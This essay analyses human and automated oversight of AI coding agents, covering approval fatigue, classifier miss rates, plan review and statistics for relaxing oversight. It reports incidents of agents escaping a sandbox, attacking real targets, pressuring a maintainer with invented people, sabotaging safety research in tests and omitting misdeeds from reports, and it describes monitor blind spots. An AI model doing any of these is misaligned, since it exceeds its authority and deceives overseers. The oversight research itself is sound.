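Missed errors also create more work later. In a hypothetical example, Bartolucci and Vivo compare tasks that take people about an hour with AI-assisted tasks that take half an hour to review, but 15% of the AI-assisted tasks later need repairs averaging about 2.3 hours. Including repairs, the AI-assisted tasks take less time on average, 0.85 hours. Yet if one task arrives every two hours, the average wait is about 0.71 hours with AI and 0.55 without, because other tasks wait behind the occasional long repair. When more than roughly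 three tasks arrive every four hours, the wait is shorter with AI.

### What users do with approval prompts

Claude Code users approve nearly every request to permit a single action, and many arrange to see fewer requests. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking. Most of these rules are broad, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program, which covers almost anything it might do. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned on bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

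Experienced users approve even less by hand. They use full auto-approval in over 40% of sessions, about twice the share for new users, according to *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of Anthropic's usage study. They also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

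*Measuring agent autonomy* interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder is more skeptical, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The figures fit both readings, since interruptions nearly double but more than 90% of turns still run without one. They don't show how closely users are watching. Users who no longer get approval prompts have to interrupt even to add a detail. Anthropic also acknowledges that part of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a default that never suited them.

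A controlled experiment gives better evidence of what reviewers catch. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so this compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Still, Turan's model would predict the drop, though not that even fresh reviewers would miss about 83% of the dangerous commands.

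The testers had no code or files of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But people who work with agents every day describe shortcuts too. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found agents' code hard to review, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this efficient rather than perfect oversight. Relying on tests may be the right policy when the review queue is long enough, but it catches only what the tests cover. Tests of the file store, for example, would not show that the accounts department needs its templates in January.

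#### People can also look too often

In laboratory experiments, people tend to check too much. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, had people predict a randomly changing signal, sampling it at their own pace. The task penalized each sample and the squared error of the prediction. People avoided long gaps between samples even when long gaps were best. Sheridan and Rouse then worked out what kind of signal would have made each person's choices nearly optimal. Someone who samples too often, for example, may be acting as if the signal changed faster than it does. Most of the students who monitored the delivery robot were also too cautious at first.

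People in the laboratory chose when to look, whereas the testers who approved almost everything had to respond whenever a permission prompt appeared and could save effort only by reading less carefully. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Letting users decide when to look might therefore help them notice more while checking fewer things, though none of these studies tested that directly.

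### Letting people edit the plan and supervise the steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested broader forms of review than approving single commands. The researchers recruited 347 online workers and analysed the results of 248, excluding those who failed attention checks or whose plans were mostly poor. Participants used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, in four groups. One group only watched, one could edit the agent's plan, one could approve or replace each action during the run, and one could do both. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than those in use now.

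The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with a correct result.

| Task | Agent's plan | No involvement | Edits the plan | Supervises the run | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Flawed | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44 | 36 | 42 | 52 |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 95 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
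| Book flights | Correct | 98 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Arrange a trip to Japan | Correct | 6 | 3 | 23 | 22 |
| Average | | 54 | 47 | 53 | 56 |

The averages don't differ significantly, but two of the tasks show how each kind of involvement can help. The currency plan put both transactions into one step, and the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one. Some people who could edit the plan fixed this, but nobody who could only supervise the run did. The trip plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan didn't help, but supervising the run raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

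Editing also damaged good plans. The scores of the three correct plans dropped from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale, and success with the alarms fell significantly. The earlier calculations for plan reading assumed that a reader never wrongly flags a safe plan, but here half the tasks had nothing to fix, and people often changed something anyway.

He and colleagues also asked whether people trusted the plan to produce a correct result. Among those who couldn't edit the plan, about 13% on average distrusted it, whether it was flawed or correct, so their distrust didn't help tell the two apart. Trusting a flawed plan wasn't always a mistake, since the credit card plan usually worked. But at least 80% of these people trusted the currency plan, which failed every time for them.

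Involvement also took time and effort. The researchers paid the group that took part in both planning and execution for an extra 10 minutes, on top of an estimated 30. People who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. The group that took part in both stages got 2 percentage points more correct results than the group that took part in neither, a difference that could easily be chance. Taking part was most worthwhile where the agent had made a mistake that people could see and correct.

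### What automated monitors catch

Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews Claude Code's actions, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, or 89%. Its rate didn't fall in longer sessions. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. If the testers had caught those 116 at the same rate as dangerous commands overall, they would have caught about 16. A company that already uses such a classifier would gain very little by having people like these testers approve every command too.

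The detection rate depends on the test, however:

| Dangerous actions in the test | Share the classifier caught |
|---|---|
| One planted command for each of 1,053 testers | 89% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 83% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 94.3% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 93% |

The figures for the real actions and the leaks come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an earlier version of the classifier. The Apollo figure includes attacks that Anthropic had seen while improving the classifier. The 83% is probably the closest to ordinary use, but it is a rough estimate because it is based on 52 cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to clean up the file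 store could cause the same mistake, because it seems to permit deletion without specifying which files.

#### Cost and false alarms

The classifier saves computation by working in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, and only the actions it flags get a slower review with written reasoning. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% when the second stage was added. But the second stage also raised the miss rate on the 52 real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%.

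Whether the second stage is worth using depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 100,000 actions the second stage prevents about 8,100 false alarms but causes about 10 more dangerous actions to be missed. It is worthwhile if a missed action does less than about 780 times as much harm as a false alarm. A user who loses a few seconds to each false alarm might accept the extra misses for edits to a draft but not for permanent deletions.

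False alarms add up over a long run even when the rate per action is low. At a rate of 0.4%, about a third of safe runs with 100 reviewed actions would have at least one false alarm. When the classifier blocks an action, Anthropic therefore tells the agent to look for a safer way instead of stopping the run. A false alarm then usually leads to one more attempt, rather than the 30 hours lost by stopping the file-store agent.

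Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says auto mode's checks may slightly increase token use, cost and delay. But they save the user much more time. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic found that adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far, perhaps because the agent's account made them seem reasonable. This is an exception to the finding that monitors do better when they can read an agent's reasoning.

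#### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Another limitation is that an AI model did the grading.

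Outsiders have reported much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review* describes a test by researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich in which auto mode missed most of the actions it should have stopped. The tasks varied in how clearly the user had stated them.

Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action, and it recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. The 13.6% figure reflects how users typically click, and Anthropic gives no figure for careful reviewers.

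#### Monitors that report afterwards

Some monitors are too slow to stop anything. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents had checked tens of millions of runs in five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many caused by employees deliberately testing it, and none at the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to investigate properly. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported, but this doesn't account for cases that both the monitor and employees missed.

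*OpenAI internal coding agent monitoring* reports that the monitor finishes its review up to 30 minutes after a run ends. For the file store, such a monitor would be too late to prevent a permanent deletion. If deleted files went to a holding folder first, half an hour would be soon enough to restore them.

### Can review be redesigned?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that overseeing agents weakens the skills that oversight requires. It draws on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to step in when needed. The paper warns that the problem could also reinforce itself if developers train agents on feedback from overseers who have stopped paying attention.

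This complicates Turan's advice to escalate less. In Turan's model, reviewers are always fresher when they see fewer actions, and they never get worse from lack of practice. If skills do fade, a company can also give its reviewers too little to review. For example, someone from accounts who reads one plan a year may forget how the folders are organized.

The paper proposes redesigning the work to address the problem it warns about. Developers could add pauses that interrupt reviewers' automatic clicking, and displays that help them catch up with what the agent is doing. Employers could rotate reviewers, train them to notice their own fatigue and give them enough hands-on work to keep their skills. These ideas come from research on automation and human attention, and the paper doesn't test them on people overseeing agents.

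Rotating reviewers would probably not be enough on its own. If it had kept all of Anthropic's testers as alert as they were early in a session, they would have caught about 17% of the dangerous commands instead of 13.6%. Having people review plans instead of single actions looks more promising. Claude Code users reject plans far more often, which suggests that they think harder about them. But participants in the study by He and colleagues also saw whole plans, and their distrust of a plan did not indicate whether it was flawed.

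A redesign can include automated monitors that handle the routine prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar option in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The agent works freely inside a sandbox (a restricted environment), and a separate AI agent reviews any action that would cross the sandbox's boundary. A user with hundreds fewer prompts to answer could spend the time reviewing one important plan, or could stop checking the agent's work altogether.

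Reviewers wouldn't have to become very good for plan review to be worthwhile. If the file-store company's plan reader caught 13.6% of risky plans, as the testers did, an hour of her time would be worthwhile only when *p* is between about 0.09 and 0.21. If she caught 5%, it would never be worthwhile. If she caught 40%, she would still miss most risky plans, but the range would widen to between about 0.03 and 0.28.

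## How can a principal learn how likely a risky plan is?

The file-store company can time its plan reader, and it can plant risky plans among the safe ones to see how many she catches. But it can learn *p*, the chance that a plan is risky, only from the agent's own plans.

Risky plans may be too rare for a principal to estimate *p* by counting them in a small sample. With a perfect reader, reading is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.0125, or one plan in 80. At that rate, a company that reads 40 plans has about a 60% chance of finding no risky ones.

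The chance also varies from task to task. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. The same workflow had run well for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the agent apparently lost her instruction when it condensed the emails to fit the model's working memory. It started deleting emails, and she couldn't stop it from her phone.

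Those weeks were evidence about how the agent behaves with a small inbox. If the file-store agent has safely cleaned up one department's folder, the company has similarly weak evidence about what the agent will do with the whole store.

### What a clean record proves

If *p* is the same for every plan and the plans are independent, the chance that *n* plans are all safe is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A company whose perfect reader finds nothing wrong with *n* plans can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

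To rule out a *p* above 0.0125, the company needs to read 240 plans and find none of them risky, which takes 240 hours. If one plan is risky, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the company needs to read about 380 plans to rule out the same values.

A reader who misses some risky plans has to read more plans to rule out the same *p*. If she catches 60% of risky plans, 240 plans without a warning rule out only a *p* above about 0.021, the value at which her reading becomes worthwhile. To rule out a *p* above 0.0125, she would need 400 plans without a warning, or nearly 1,800 if she caught only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

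These bounds are stricter than the company's decision requires. A perfect reading saves 80*p* hours on average, so the company should act on its average estimate of *p*, not on the highest plausible value. If every value of *p* seemed equally likely at the start, Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* clean plans. This estimate reaches 0.0125 after 78 plans, about a third of 240.

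Requiring 240 clean plans would also hold back many good agents. An agent with a *p* of 0.005 has only a 30% chance of producing 240 plans without a risky one, even though reading each plan takes an hour and saves only 0.4 hours on average.

Laplace's estimate starts by assuming that an agent that makes risky plans 90% of the time is just as likely as one that makes them 1% of the time, which is very pessimistic about a commercial product. A company usually knows something about an agent before the first run, and its initial beliefs can change the estimate a lot.

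### Reading in order to learn

So far, we have valued reading a plan only by what it saves on that plan. If the agent has many more jobs to do, reading one plan also helps the company decide whether to read later ones.

Suppose the company believes that a new agent has a 90% chance of being careful, with a *p* of 0.001, and a 10% chance of being careless, with a *p* of 0.05. The agent will make 1,000 runs. The average *p* is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.0059. A perfect reading of one plan takes an hour and saves 80 × 0.0059 = 0.47 hours on average. That is a net loss of about 0.53 hours, so no plan is worth reading when judged on its own.

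But reading a plan gains the company 3 hours on average if the agent is careless and loses it 0.92 hours if the agent is careful, so the company would like to know which agent it has. Suppose it reads the first 60 plans and continues only if it finds a risky one.

- **If the agent is careful,** the company loses 55 hours on the first 60 plans. There is a 5.8% chance that one of them is risky, and the company then reads the other 940 as well, losing another 865 hours. The average loss is about 106 hours.
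- **If the agent is careless,** the company gains 180 hours on the first 60 plans. There is a 95.4% chance that at least one is risky, and the company then gains another 2,820 hours by reading the rest. The average gain is about 2,870 hours.

Weighting these by 90% and 10% gives an average gain of about 192 hours. The table compares this with other policies by the hours each gains over 1,000 runs, relative to reading nothing.

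| Policy | Careful agent | Careless agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read every plan | −920 | 3,000 | −528 |
| Read 60, continue only after a risky plan | −106 | 2,870 | 192 |
| Know from the start which agent it is | 0 | 3,000 | 300 |

The last row again assumes Howard's clairvoyant, so reading could gain at most 300 hours by identifying the agent. Any number of trial readings from 30 to 60 gains between about 189 and 199 hours, so the exact number matters much less than the number of future runs. If the agent had only 50 runs to make, the best policy of this kind would gain about 0.3 hours, because the company would have almost no time to use what it had learned.

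After 60 clean plans, the chance that the agent is careless has fallen from 10% to about 0.5%, and the estimate of *p* is 0.0013, so the company should stop reading. Someone who saw the same 60 plans but started from Laplace's assumption would estimate *p* at 1/62, or 0.016, and would keep reading.

A principal who catches only 60% of risky plans gains much less from reading the first 60 plans, about 39 hours. This is partly because she may not notice that the agent is careless, and partly because her later readings save less time.

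The calculation also assumes that the damage from unread plans stays hidden until the 1,000 runs are over. If every loss were obvious at once, the company could run plans unread and start reading only if a loss occurred in the first 60 runs. It would gain about 235 hours that way, more than it gains from the trial readings. Reading to learn the risk is therefore most useful when damage is discovered late, as with templates that nobody opens until January, or when losses are so large that the company can't wait for one to happen before it starts reading.

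### What tests of agents have measured

The company might not need to do the reading if someone else had already measured *p*. Several measured rates for AI agents existed by late 2026, and they differ greatly.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs (8.2%). In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but a human maintainer refused.

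AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous behaviour. It had not told the agents to avoid the open internet or social engineering. In some runs, it had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. Simon Willison, a software developer, was not at all surprised that agents with internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

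Even within this test, the rate varied by model. Nine of the 10 runs came from the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and one came from the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%). The other five models had none in 44 runs, but by the rule of three, that only puts their combined rate below about 7%.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Ten runs that influence each other are weaker evidence about the rate than ten independent runs, and the rule of three, which assumes independence, doesn't strictly apply to the clean runs.

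SmarterArticles reports a broader test by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of thousands of runs. This rate isn't an estimate of *p* for the file store, because exceeding authority doesn't always cause a loss. For example, the company may not mind if an agent tidies an extra folder without permission.

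ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* covers a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals by Salt Labs, part of a company that sells security products. In the survey, 49.8% confirmed or suspected that an agent in their organisation had done something unintended or unauthorised in the past year. This is a rate per organisation, so it is weak evidence of how often a single run goes wrong. If a typical organisation made 1,000 independent runs a year, a *p* of about 0.0007 would be enough to affect half of organisations. With 100 runs, it would take a *p* of about 0.007.

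### What developers see in ordinary use

Developers' own monitoring gives much lower figures. Anthropic monitored internal use of Claude Opus 5 and found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. In one case, the model used a command-line tool to fetch a web page against its instructions and didn't tell the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also gives a figure below 0.01% for behaviour such as working around classifiers and overstating what the user had authorised.

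AISI's 8.2% is more than 800 times as high, but the two figures measure different things. A completion is usually a single response from the model, and a long run can contain hundreds. If each completion had an independent 0.01% chance of a circumvention, about 1% of runs with 100 completions would include a circumvention. With about 126 completions per run, the share would reach 1.25%, the point at which a perfect plan check becomes worthwhile. The file-store company can't tell from the published per-completion figure whether its own risk per run is above or below 1.25%.

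Anthropic's monitored traffic came from inside the company and included some evaluation transcripts. Anthropic's staff presumably write a lot of code and rarely clean up other people's folders. The monitoring could also miss the plans the file-store company is worried about, because its categories don't match them. Deleting the January templates, for example, would break no network restriction.

Monitors can also miss what they are looking for. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier Anthropic assessment, argues that the assessment relies on incomplete reasoning traces and underestimates how often the model recognises a test. It adds that most of the evaluators come from the same model family and may share its assumptions. The critique claims that some of the assessment's conclusions are too confident, but not that the model is unsafe.

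A bad run can go unnoticed for months, as OpenAI's incidents show. By October 2026 its public list contained 19 incidents, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. Most happened in May or June, but OpenAI identified or published them months later. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes one from 26 June, in which a model spent test currency with no real value from someone else's account and left this out of its final report. OpenAI discovered it on 25 September, so anyone counting clean runs in July would have included it.

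Anthropic reported a rate below 0.01%, but in the same document it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

A company can still use published rates as a starting estimate. They suggest that an agent working on a nearly impossible task with its safeguards off is far more dangerous than one doing ordinary work. But the company still needs the first 60 readings, because none of the published rates comes from this agent cleaning up this file store.

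### When a new model arrives

Even a long record of the company's own may not apply to the next version of the agent. In one test that Anthropic reports, models had the opportunity to continue sabotaging AI safety research. Mythos Preview did so 1.7% of the time, the later Mythos 5 did so 13.6% of the time, and Opus 5 did so in 2 of 1,482 cases, or 0.1%. On this measure, a company that had relied on its experience with Mythos Preview would have underestimated Mythos 5 by a factor of eight. (All these models can tell the tests from real use when asked, so their rates at work may be different.)

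The failures can be new in kind as well as more frequent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one experiment, OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on had instructions to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up on this step, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub.

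OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows the whole run, and then restored limited access. It checked the monitor by replaying some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than had been caught before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity.

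The file-store company could use replays to estimate *p* for a new version. After a year, it knows which files people went on to use. It could have the new version plan last year's cleanups, listing the files to delete, and use software to check those lists against the files people used. This could cover 240 plans without taking 240 hours of anyone's time. It would reveal only the kinds of loss that this comparison can detect, and OpenAI warns that test conditions never perfectly match actual use.

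Frequent updates also make learning less valuable. If each version is as uncertain as the agent in the earlier example, and a new one arrives every 50 runs, the company gains almost nothing from trial readings because it replaces each version before it can make much use of what it learned. This gives the company a reason to stay on one version for 1,000 runs if it can.

### Relaxing oversight as the record grows

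International guidance on AI agents now favours graduated autonomy, in which an agent starts under close supervision and needs fewer approvals as it proves reliable. The 60 trial readings are a simple version of this. How long the trial should last depends on how large a loss a risky plan could cause.

The next table assumes the usual 20-hour fallback and a perfect reader who takes an hour per plan. It gives the value of *p* below which reading is not worthwhile, and the number of clean plans needed to show with 95% confidence that *p* is below that value.

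| Loss from a risky plan, in hours | Reading stops being worthwhile below | Clean plans needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.0125 | 240 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | About 2,900 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | About 30,000 |

If deleted files go to a holding folder, a risky plan loses the company 30 hours, and the company can relax its monitoring after about a month of daily cleanups. If a risky plan could destroy the file store and its backups, the company could not realistically collect a long enough record to justify relaxing.

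Rare, large losses are also the least likely to show up in an agent's record. Suppose one agent makes a plan that loses 100 hours once in every 20 runs, and another makes a plan that loses 10,000 hours once in every 2,000. If the principal doesn't read the plans, both lose an average of 5 hours per run. Over 240 runs, the first agent's plan would almost certainly cause a loss, but the second's has an 89% chance of causing none. A policy that rewards clean records would then hold back the first agent and promote the second.

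The blogger thezvi makes a similar objection about AI development as a whole in *Claude Opus 4.8*. He argues that by default the true risk keeps rising until the harm happens, and that the lack of a big disaster so far is only modest evidence against this.

The company can avoid much of the problem by relaxing oversight for only some actions. After 30 clean plans, it might stop reading plans that only move files to the holding folder, but keep reading every plan that deletes files permanently or touches the backups. Better still, it could remove the agent's access to the backups, which limits the loss whatever *p* is.

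A company also has to decide when to tighten oversight again. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it admits it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. A company that stops reading plans altogether will struggle to notice such a change.

Suppose the company reads one plan in 20, chosen at random, and an update raises *p* from 0.001 to 0.05. The company will take 400 runs on average to find the first risky plan, and by then about 19 others will have run, losing 1,900 hours. If it instead reads the first 60 plans after every update, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one risky plan. The company should therefore do most of its reading right after a change of model, task or permissions.

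The random readings are still useful for detecting changes that nobody announces. A vendor may adjust a model without telling its customers, or the accounts department may start keeping its templates in a folder that the agent has always treated as abandoned.
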